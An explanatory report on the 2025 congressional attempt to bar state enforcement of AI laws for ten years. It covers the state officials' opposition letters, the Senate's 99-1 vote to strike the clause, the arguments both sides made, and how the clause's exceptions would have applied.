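# State Opposition to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's AI Moratorium

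## The proposed ten-year ban and the three letters against it

The AI moratorium was a clause in the 2025 US budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", that would have barred states and localities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added it in May. State officials of both parties then sent Congress three letters opposing it. The first came from 40 attorneys general (their states' chief legal officers, who enforce consumer protection law) in mid-May, the second from 260 state legislators in early June, and the third from 17 Republican governors in late June. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

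### The clause and the budget bill

The clause, quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, would have barred states and their localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. States could still have passed AI laws, but could not have enforced them. The bill defined an "automated decision system" as software whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision, so the ban would have covered programs that score loan applicants as well as chatbots. Lawyers disputed how far the clause's exceptions reached.

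Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains. The moratorium was express preemption, with no federal AI rules to replace the state ones.

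The idea dates from May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed a "learning period" modeled on a 1998 law that suspended state taxes on internet access. His proposal would have held back burdensome new federal mandates as well as state ones. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the phrase at a hearing in early May 2025 and asked four technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, whether they would support a ten-year learning period. Altman was unsure what the term meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach, and the others agreed. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* reports that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told reporters the House wording came from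 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and fellow members of the House's AI task force.

Supporters had a practical reason to use a budget bill. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats, as Inside Global Tech pointed out. The law caps debate on a budget reconciliation bill at 20 hours, so the Senate needs no separate vote to end debate and can pass the bill by simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2025). But a reconciliation bill has to keep to the budget. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that is extraneous to the budget, and if the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill survives. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions would break the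 rule.

The drafters therefore needed to link the moratorium to money, so they put it in section 43201 of the committee's text, next to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. The placement was deliberate, according to *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In committee, Obernolte argued that the ban was needed to "safeguard" the spending, apparently because differing state laws would slow the spread of the products the government meant to buy. The argument was weak, and according to Inside Global Tech, the parliamentarian might well find any effect on the budget merely incidental to the policy.

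### From the committee to the Senate floor

Guthrie released the text on Sunday 11 May, two days before the committee met to amend and approve it. On the day of the meeting, the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislators and their staff in all 50 states, asked the committee to drop the clause. The conference's director, Tim Storey, wrote in a letter quoted by Government Technology that broad preemption of state AI laws "would certainly violate the Byrd Rule". The session lasted 26 hours, into 14 May. An amendment to strike the moratorium, offered by Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, failed 24 to 29.

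The attorneys general wrote on Friday 16 May, led by two Democrats (Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont) and two Republicans (John Formella of New Hampshire and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee). The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) lists signatories from 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands, though politicians and reporters have often spoken of "40 states". An update to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* notes that the House Budget Committee voted the whole bill down the same day. The vote stemmed from a dispute among Republicans over spending and delayed the bill by only a few days.

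On 22 May the House passed the bill with the moratorium in it, despite the attorneys general's opposition, by 215 votes to 214. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* described the vote as largely along party lines. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on X on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no. If she had voted no and no other vote had changed, the bill would have failed.

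The legislators' letter came out on the day of Greene's post. Its 260 signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, with at least one from every state. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House of Representatives, and Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate, signed first. The coalition's own account, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, lists the organisers as the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation, Common Sense, Encode, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. They appear to have sought the near-equal split between the parties, though none of them has said so. The letter is good evidence that opposition crossed party lines and state borders, but it is weak evidence of what the typical legislator thought, because the signatories made up under 4 per cent of the country's roughly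 7,400 state legislators.

By then the bill was in the Senate, where Cruz had to get the moratorium past the Byrd rule. His committee's text, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) dated to 5 June, replaced the flat ban with a condition on federal money. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion scheme to extend internet service. A state could in principle refuse the money and keep its laws. Cruz presented the condition as applying to $500 million in new AI infrastructure funding, but opponents warned that the whole $42 billion was at risk. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) judged that tying the moratorium to broadband funding backfired, because it gave opponents a second objection and drew closer scrutiny from the parliamentarian.

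On 18 June, two of the attorneys general who had signed in May, Skrmetti and Nick Brown, a Democrat from Washington State, held a virtual press conference with two members of the Senate Commerce Committee. They were Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Both senators already opposed the moratorium, as the committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* shows. A week later the officers of the National Conference of State Legislatures (2025), led by the president pro tempore of Utah's Senate, urged all senators to reject the clause and its broadband condition.

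On Friday 27 June the parliamentarian ruled that Cruz's provision could stay in the bill so long as its conditions applied only to the $500 million. Later that day 17 Republican governors asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to remove it. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* reports both events. The group was led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former press secretary from Donald Trump's first term, who had published an article against the moratorium in the Washington Post that week. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and Trump's aims for AI, but objected to "one small portion".

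Nine of the 17 governors led states whose attorneys general had not signed in May: Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska and Wyoming. Only Florida, Kentucky, Texas and West Virginia had neither a governor nor an attorney general among the signatories. Kentucky and Texas were the home states of Guthrie and Cruz.

News From The States reported that Blackburn and Cruz reached a compromise on Sunday 29 June. It cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. The condition would apply to states that accepted a share of the $500 million. If a state accepted any of the new money and then enforced a forbidden law, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded" to it. That phrase was not expressly limited to the new money, which gave opponents some ground for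 their larger fear.

The deal lasted about a day. On Monday night Blackburn withdrew from it and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole section. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz told the Senate that the compromise had been "set to pass", that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, and that the other side had backed out a couple of hours earlier. Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, which took place after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. Cruz voted to strike. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against the amendment. The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill two days later, and the moratorium did not become law.

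### What the letters contributed

The 99 votes are a poor measure of how much senators disliked the moratorium. Once Cruz had given up, voting to keep the clause would have hurt a senator at home without achieving anything. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had seemed like it might survive only hours earlier. He had fought it, so he had no motive to play down the victory. The collapse of the compromise on Monday needs more explanation than the vote.

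Blackburn gave the most direct testimony. On the floor, minutes before the vote, she regretted that the negotiators had not found a compromise "that would protect our Governors, our legislators, State legislators, our attorneys general", along with House members who had "expressed concern over this language". Governors, state legislators and attorneys general were the three groups that wrote the letters, but she did not mention the letters or say that they had changed her mind. In a written statement that day, published in her office's release *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she gave another reason, that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it passes its own laws on children's safety and privacy online. The release also included thanks from Skrmetti.

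She was one of four Republican senators who had spoken against the clause from the start of the Senate debate, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, so the governors cannot have converted her. Bill Lee, the governor of her own state, signed their letter on the Friday, but she still made her deal with Cruz on the Sunday. The deal had collapsed by Monday night. The Daily Caller News Foundation attributed this to an outcry from child safety advocates, a group of Republican governors and many House Republicans. Axios stressed the advocacy groups, who told her that a loophole would deprive Tennessee of its protections for children and artists. On either account, the governors' objections may have influenced her that Monday, but as one pressure among several.

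Other participants gave their own accounts of why the moratorium failed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell credited the 17 governors, 40 attorneys general, and groups from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left with rallying against the proposal. Sanders called the result "a monumental win for state leaders". The headline of the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed* hints that her calls led to the removal, but in the text she thanked Blackburn for "getting this vote through". Cantwell and Sanders both had an interest in presenting the result as a win for state officials. Cruz had the opposite interest, and on the floor he blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical leftwing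 groups". As Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him.

Reporters covering the defeat found a good deal of pressure unrelated to the letters. The Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* credits conservative think tanks and activists as well as Republican governors. One of the activists, Mike Davis, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Thierer, whose idea the moratorium had been, thought the deciding factor was Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech".

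The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) gave a simpler explanation, that a handful of Republican dissenters was enough because Democrats were united and the Republican majority was slim. The vote count supports this and shows why Blackburn mattered so much. The 47 senators on the Democratic side and the four early Republican opponents, including Blackburn, made 51, a bare majority to strike the clause. Without her they had 50, and a tied amendment fails in the Senate, as one on school vouchers did that same night. This count assumes no other Republican would have broken ranks, which nobody had a chance to test.

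The case for a larger effect rests on the letter's timing and the states the governors led. They wrote on a Friday, and the Senate had struck the moratorium by Tuesday morning. Their 17 states had 32 of the 53 Republican senators, including Thune. A senator takes a political risk by voting to suspend his own state's laws over the written objection of a governor from his own party. That risk plausibly made Republicans more willing to drop the clause once the deal fell apart, but this is an inference. Neither Blackburn nor Cantwell, the two senators who led the effort to strike it, said that a letter had changed anyone's vote.

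## The states' arguments and the supporters' replies

The attorneys general, legislators and governors all objected that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing their AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Supporters mostly presented it as a pause. They argued that 50 different sets of state rules would do more harm than a delay, and that Congress would use the time to write national rules. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether Congress would act.

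### Laboratories of democracy

The idea of states as laboratories goes back to Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that one state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. The Republican governors ended their letter by asking Congress to let states be "the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be". The legislators used the same phrase and, in a passage that StateScoop quoted, called state and local governments "more nimble in their response than Congress and federal agencies". Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah state representative who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

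The evidence supports the claim that states act faster than Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, cite a New York University count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Some of those laws did little regulating, since 16 states set up bodies to study AI and 15 paid for research. But Rubenstein points out in *Federalism & Algorithms* that Congress considered dozens of AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed none that regulated the private market.

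Colorado's experiment with AI regulation went badly but stayed mostly local. To prevent discrimination, its 2024 law placed duties on companies that make or use AI for important decisions about jobs, housing, education or health care. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas legislators cut theirs back before passing it. Colorado postponed its law to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, the Justice Department joined the case, and the court halted enforcement, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Companies had to plan for the law for two years, but it never applied to them. The governor signed a narrower replacement before the original took effect, The Center Square reported in *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

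Supporters doubted that AI experiments would stay local, because companies sell the same models everywhere. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, wrote that supporters had based their case largely on stopping California and New York from imposing European-style regulation on the rest of the country. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, answered the appeal to states' rights by arguing that the Constitution requires an integrated national market. Frazier (2026) later made that argument more fully in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

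The objection is stronger for some laws than for others. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the development of large models forms a national market, since a developer pays high upfront costs and then sells nearly the same product to everyone. They see less need for uniform rules on uses such as screening mortgage applications, where states have long experience. The moratorium covered laws on both development and use. The 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove it, even though it was supposed to shield their states from California's laws.

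The governors also objected to the procedure, writing that Congress was "burying" the provision "without a thoughtful public debate". Greene's admission that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause gave them a good example. The legislators complained that the ban would end debate in the states as well. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) uses California's SB 1047 to show what such debates can achieve even when a bill fails. The 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which Governor Newsom vetoed, drew strong opposition from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, though all three had expressed support for government oversight in Congress.

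### Consumer protection

The attorneys general objected mainly to the harm to consumers. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *US states oppose AI regulation ban in Trump tax bill* quotes their warning that the effect would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms" from AI. They expected the moratorium to affect hundreds of existing and pending laws from both Republican and Democratic legislatures. The legislators listed laws on consumer transparency, government technology purchases, patient protection, and artists' rights. The governors complained that people would have to wait for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. The attorneys general had their own interest in opposing the moratorium, since they would have lost enforcement powers, but they also handle consumers' complaints.

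On 23 June, six Democratic attorneys general and California's privacy regulator wrote separately to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), named specific rights at risk. More than a dozen state privacy laws let people refuse to have a company process their personal data automatically for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The signatories feared that the moratorium would suspend this right, even though the right comes from general privacy laws. They gave the example of workplace software that reveals an employee's pregnancy or monitors union activity.

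Obernolte replied that the clause exempted ordinary consumer protection law. Others stressed that the loss would be temporary. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told reporters that a pause would give Congress room to develop "clear, consistent and nationwide policies".

The clause did not require Congress to pass federal rules during the pause. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, criticised the clause for having no end date tied to progress on policy. A pause might also have made federal rules less likely. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress tends to regulate a new technology when companies fear a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. A company free of state requirements for ten years would have had less reason to accept a federal rule.

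### Children

The governors cited an Arkansas law against making sexually explicit AI images of real people, "especially children". The legislators wrote of new online threats to "young people". They also argued that, given "the long absence of federal action" on the harms of social media, Congress should not bar state AI laws before it had acted itself, according to the coalition's account, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

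The attorneys general's letter does not explicitly mention children. This is surprising because attorneys general from all 50 states had already warned Congress that people were using AI to harm children, including by making sexual abuse material (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). When 36 of them opposed a later ban in November 2025, they listed children among the groups most at risk (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

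Guffey, who led the legislators' letter, told reporters that children would die if states could not regulate AI. He cited a Florida teenager who had died by suicide after heavy use of an AI companion.

The example of explicit images was weaker than it looked, because the text the House passed exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Bans that made such images a crime could therefore have survived. Congress had also just passed the Take It Down Act, for which Guffey had campaigned, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It had passed nothing comparable on AI companions. Supporters seem to have taken the argument seriously, because the compromise between Cruz and Blackburn exempted state laws on children's online safety.

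### The patchwork and small firms

The figure supporters cited most was 1,000, the approximate number of AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Thierer and Frazier used it in the title of an article, cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that called on Congress to take preemption seriously. MultiState, a government affairs firm, had counted more than 1,000 bills by June. The National Conference of State Legislatures (2025), which opposed the moratorium, counted about 550 in mid-May. The two probably defined an AI bill differently. Both counts overstate the number of laws companies would have to obey, because most bills never become law. Many of the 107 laws of 2024 were also narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

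Obernolte was more worried about where the bills were heading. He said at a House hearing that Congress had "a limited amount of legislative runway" before "the states get too far ahead". The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published a coalition letter supporting the moratorium. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025), which links to that letter, summed up the benefits as consistency, less legal fragmentation and time for Congress to write a national framework.

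Supporters argued that differing state laws would hurt small firms most, since large companies can more easily pay lawyers to help them comply with them all. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate that complying with a California law similar to Colorado's would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year, and suggests the cost would grow as more states added laws. That is a serious expense for a startup, but the estimate is for a law that covers larger businesses, and a second state's law would cost less to follow if it resembled the first.

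Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, agreed with the supporters. He had signed his state's AI law in 2024 while urging Congress to replace it. That June, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) warned in a joint letter that complying with many states' rules "deters investment and hamstrings small technology firms". Weiser, the attorney general who later helped lead the letter against the moratorium, thus shared the supporters' concern about the patchwork, but he preferred to address it with a comprehensive federal law. Polis went further in 2025, when his office told the Reason Foundation that he favoured "pre-empting state law for several years to give Congress time". Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported in December that he still backed a national framework.

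Polis's support carries some weight because he had no partisan reason to help House Republicans and had seen the difficulties of a broad AI law at first hand. But he supported a pause of "several years" leading to national consumer protections, and the House clause did not guarantee them. Colorado also had a milder remedy available in a 2025 bill that would have exempted businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue, but the bill failed in May.

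The six attorneys general called the patchwork problem overstated, mainly because states copy from one another. Nearly 20 states had passed broad privacy laws since California's in 2018, and they described these laws as "remarkably consistent" because states had worked together on them. In April 2025, privacy regulators from seven states formed a group to coordinate further. The attorneys general added that technology companies had prospered under the state privacy laws, and that federal laws on medical and financial privacy let states add stronger protections.

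The point about copying is a good one, but the comparison with privacy law may make the states' case look stronger than it is. Omer Tene, a lawyer at Goodwin, told Bracy in *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* that state AI bills were becoming far more fragmented than privacy law. The technology industry's prosperity is also weak evidence, because it does not show how small firms fared or how much faster they might have grown. Another reply, in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, is that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with differing state rules. Cars and food are poor examples, because Congress eventually overrode some state laws on both.

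### Competition with China

Supporters also argued that a tangle of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. The Week's *Why do GOP lawmakers want to ban state-level AI regulation?* reports that they considered the measure necessary for American dominance in AI.

The governors accepted that aim. They called AI "the next front in industrial competition" with China and pointed out that states had barred companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party from owning farmland and property near military bases. But they refused to "sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity" of Americans to compete, and said that state laws already encouraged AI's growth while curbing its excesses. Just Security denied that there was a trade-off, arguing that clear rules build trust and so help companies find customers.

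Neither side offered a measurement of how much state laws slowed AI companies down. Without one, the argument about China adds little to the argument about a patchwork of state laws, because differing laws that barely slowed companies would do little to help China.

### Could Congress have imposed the ban?

Several state legislators argued that the moratorium was unconstitutional as well as unwise. Heidi Balderree, a Republican senator in Utah, called federal interference with the states "a constitutional issue". Guffey said that if the moratorium passed, he would try to pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court".

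Congress can preempt state laws on business that crosses state lines, including the AI business. But it may not order state governments to pass laws or refrain from passing them. The Supreme Court derives this ban on "commandeering" from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

In the leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting but did not itself make betting illegal. The Court held that the law was a direct command to the states, and that a federal provision counts as preemption only if it imposes restrictions or confers rights on private actors. It contrasted the betting law with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from enforcing laws on airline prices, routes and services. The Court considered that Act valid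 because it read it as giving airlines a federal right to decide these matters themselves.

Just Security considered the AI moratorium much closer to the betting law because its text addressed only the states and there was no federal framework for AI like the one for airlines. It argued that if barring states from regulating private actors were enough to give those actors a federal right, Congress could pass off any command to the states as preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins also read *Murphy* as requiring federal rules for private actors, and Tene saw a tension between the case and the moratorium.

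Riggs, then a student at Yale Law School, reached the opposite conclusion in *Moratoria After Murphy*, despite thinking that broad preemption without a federal standard would be bad policy. The Court had said in *Murphy* that the phrasing of a preemption clause does not settle the matter, and it had never struck down an express preemption clause because too few federal rules came with it. Courts do look for a federal scheme when Congress has not mentioned preemption, but they do so to work out what Congress intended.

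Riggs also pointed out that courts strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject, as they did with an Illinois rule about truck mudflaps. Riggs argued that if the Constitution can displace state law without a federal replacement, Congress can surely do the same by statute. On this view, the moratorium would have given people and companies a right to be free of state AI laws for ten years.

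Riggs seems to have the better argument. Just Security overstates the risk that any command could pass as a private right. The betting law could not, because it stopped states from lifting restrictions on private people and so gave nobody a new freedom. The moratorium, by contrast, would have suspended restrictions.

No court has ruled on the point. Hung also warned that judges might read the moratorium narrowly because its definitions were vague, and the Supreme Court held in *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991) that Congress must be clear when it displaces core state powers. Cruz's version raised a separate constitutional question of whether its conditions on federal money amounted to coercion, which would make them impermissible.

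### How often Congress has done it

The states had a stronger historical argument. The six attorneys general called it "highly unusual" for Congress to preempt state law without a federal law on the same subject, and the survey by Fu and Phillips-Robins supports them. When Congress overrode state rules on car emissions in 1967, it had already authorised federal ones, and it let California seek permission to keep its own. Congress later replaced state rules on nutrition labels with strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, also found that well-designed preemption was usually narrow and often came with strong federal protections.

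Fu and Phillips-Robins found that preemption works best after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. They saw no such conflict over AI in 2025. They also described how quickly Congress can respond to a single state. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in force for less than a month when President Obama signed a bill replacing it with a much weaker national standard. That example undercuts Obernolte's fear that Congress would run out of time.

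The supporters' best precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which inspired Thierer. Congress suspended state taxes without putting a federal tax in their place, so it had imposed something like a bare moratorium before. But the law covered one kind of tax on what was then a small business. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* contrasted this with a ban reaching into every traditional area of state power, and noted that some scholars doubt whether even the tax moratorium is lawful after *Murphy*. Congress originally set the tax moratorium to last three years, then repeatedly extended it and made it permanent in 2016, which gave state officials some reason to doubt that a ten-year pause on AI laws would end on time.

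## Which state laws could no longer have been enforced

How much state law the moratorium would have suspended depended on its exceptions. Obernolte, who helped draft it, said the exceptions left ordinary consumer protection law alone, while some opponents said they exempted no state laws. The wording also changed several times between May and the end of June, so a law could be enforceable under one version but not the next.

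### The committee's text

The ban was broad largely because of its definitions. It used a 2020 federal statute's definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet goals set by people. It defined an AI system as any tool that ran on AI "in whole or in part". *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, says these definitions could have covered social media feeds as well as chatbots.

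The committee then listed laws that states could still enforce. The simplest exception, as Inside Global Tech summarised it, protected laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or streamline procedures for adopting it. For example, a state could have kept a law that sped up permits for self-driving cars.

The main exception was much harder to read, and Zweifel-Keegan worked through its double negatives in *Policy analysis*. A law that placed a "substantive" requirement on AI would be unenforceable for ten years. These requirements included design, documentation, civil liability and taxes. A requirement could be exempt if it came from federal law, or if it came from a generally applicable law (one that does not single out AI) and applied "in the same manner" to non-AI systems that "provide comparable functions". Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, reflect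 costs and treat AI like comparable systems.

Because the drafters joined these exceptions with "and", a literal reading required a law to satisfy all of them. A fraud statute would not have qualified, because its purpose is not to help AI spread. But if each exception stood alone, any law that charged no fee would have been exempt, and the ban would have forbidden little. The drafters presumably meant that a law could qualify either by helping AI or by being general, and in both cases could charge only fair fees. The June compromise rearranged the paragraphs, probably to make this clear, according to *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank.

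### How the wording changed

The text the House passed, published by the U.S. Congress, limited the ban to AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". It also let states enforce any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". Tech Policy Press lists both as late amendments. Because of the words "to the extent", if a state law made a deepfake a crime and also let the victim sue, prosecutors could still have brought charges, but the victim's right to sue would have needed another exception.

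Cruz's text of 5 June, reprinted in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), broadened the exception for general laws. It dropped the comparable-functions test except for fees and bonds, and protected requirements under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Common law is law that judges develop through their decisions, including most negligence law.

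The Senate's text of 5 June also left out the exception for criminal penalties, though sources disagree about this. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Cantwell discussed the House and Senate versions together and wrote that states could still enforce criminal laws on AI deepfakes. Haykel wrote that the Senate had removed the exception. The bill texts show that Haykel was right, since the House's list of exceptions includes criminal penalties and the Senate's does not. The five-year compromise does not seem to have restored the exception, because Cantwell's office then listed criminal laws against intimate images among those at risk.

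This makes the governors' example of explicit AI images stronger than it seems when compared with the House text. The governors wrote on 27 June, when senators were working from Cruz's version.

Cruz's version tied the moratorium to broadband money, so its reach also depended on which states had to accept the condition. The text of 25 June applied to states receiving funds under "this section". The Center for American Progress pointed out that "this section" was the statute behind the entire $42 billion program, and that every state would have had to certify compliance in its reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran the program, wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which is hard to reconcile with Cruz's description of the scheme as voluntary. A rewrite two days later addressed nearly all of the Center's objections, but the Center was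 still concerned about one phrase on funding.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* promised that the program would not affect participating states' "tech-neutral laws", such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property.

The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn went further and named the kinds of laws it was meant to protect, including those on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But it protected these laws only if they could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and critics thought this condition removed much of the protection.

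### Would ordinary consumer law have survived?

Four days after the attorneys general wrote, Obernolte called their complaint about consumer protection "spurious", Privacy Daily's *House Republican* reported. He said the drafters had "specifically carved out exemptions for broadly based regulations" and that states could still enforce laws on deceptive business practices "as long as they don't specifically target artificial intelligence".

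The fullest attack on this reading is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, which reprints the committee text. It argues that the exception for general laws saved nothing, because it depended on how a law treated non-AI technology with "comparable functions", and often no such technology exists. AI usually replaces a person, and the clause did not provide for a comparison with people. The paper also argues that the definition of AI covered virtually all modern software, leaving nothing comparable outside it. On the paper's reading, the moratorium would have blocked lawsuits over fraud and wrongful death and exempted self-driving cars from speed limits.

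The paper overstates its case on fraud and speeding laws. A company that lies to customers breaks a fraud statute whether it uses a chatbot, a recorded message or a web page. Speed limits apply to a self-driving car just as they do to a car with basic cruise control. These laws treat AI like older technology, so it is doubtful that they "regulate" AI.

Its objection is much stronger for laws about scoring and recommending, such as state privacy laws that let people opt out of automated profiling. Software that turns personal data into a score that influences a decision is very close to the bill's definition of an automated decision system. A court looking for a comparable system outside the ban might have found none, even though the right to opt out applies to old and new software alike. Zweifel-Keegan thought states would have lost these rules and kept the rest of their privacy laws. Medical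 licensing has a similar problem, because a program that recommends surgery replaces a doctor and probably meets the bill's definition of AI whatever method it uses.

Obernolte was therefore right about the standard deceptive-practices case, but he did not address much of the attorneys general's complaint. They were largely defending laws that target AI, which he accepted the moratorium would suspend. At a House hearing the next day, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, testified that traditional consumer protection laws could not deal with every harm specific to AI.

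Courts would have had to settle the cases in between. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means for AI and no precedent that helped much, and he expected courts to reach different answers. Companies could probably have started these disputes themselves. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, noted that the Senate text forbade states to enforce certain laws and did not make the loss of federal money the only remedy. Courts had allowed private lawsuits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. A company could have asked a federal court for a ruling before a state sued it, or raised the moratorium as a defence once sued. Even a state with a sound fraud case might have had to spend time and money answering that defence.

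### The laws the letters named

The attorneys general listed state laws on AI-made explicit material, deepfakes meant to mislead voters, algorithms that set rents, spam calls and texts, telling consumers when they are dealing with AI, and the use of a person's identity. The six attorneys general who wrote in June added the right to opt out of automated profiling. The Republican governors named Arkansas's laws on explicit images, likeness and AI copyright, and Utah's disclosure law.

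These lists do not show how many laws states would have had to stop enforcing, because the footnotes to the attorneys general's letter mix enacted laws with pending bills. Where a bill was still pending, the moratorium would have kept the state from enforcing a future law without removing any protection its residents already had.

Most of the groups did contain enacted laws by mid-2025. Cantwell's summary cites election deepfake laws in Washington State, Montana and Arizona. All of them carry civil remedies or penalties, so the House's criminal exception would not have covered them. The summary also counts 17 states, including Guthrie's Kentucky and Cruz's Texas, whose privacy laws let people opt out of profiling, although some of those laws had not yet taken effect. Utah's disclosure law had applied since May 2024. Maine passed a disclosure law for chatbots on 12 June 2025, after the attorneys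 general and legislators had sent their letters.

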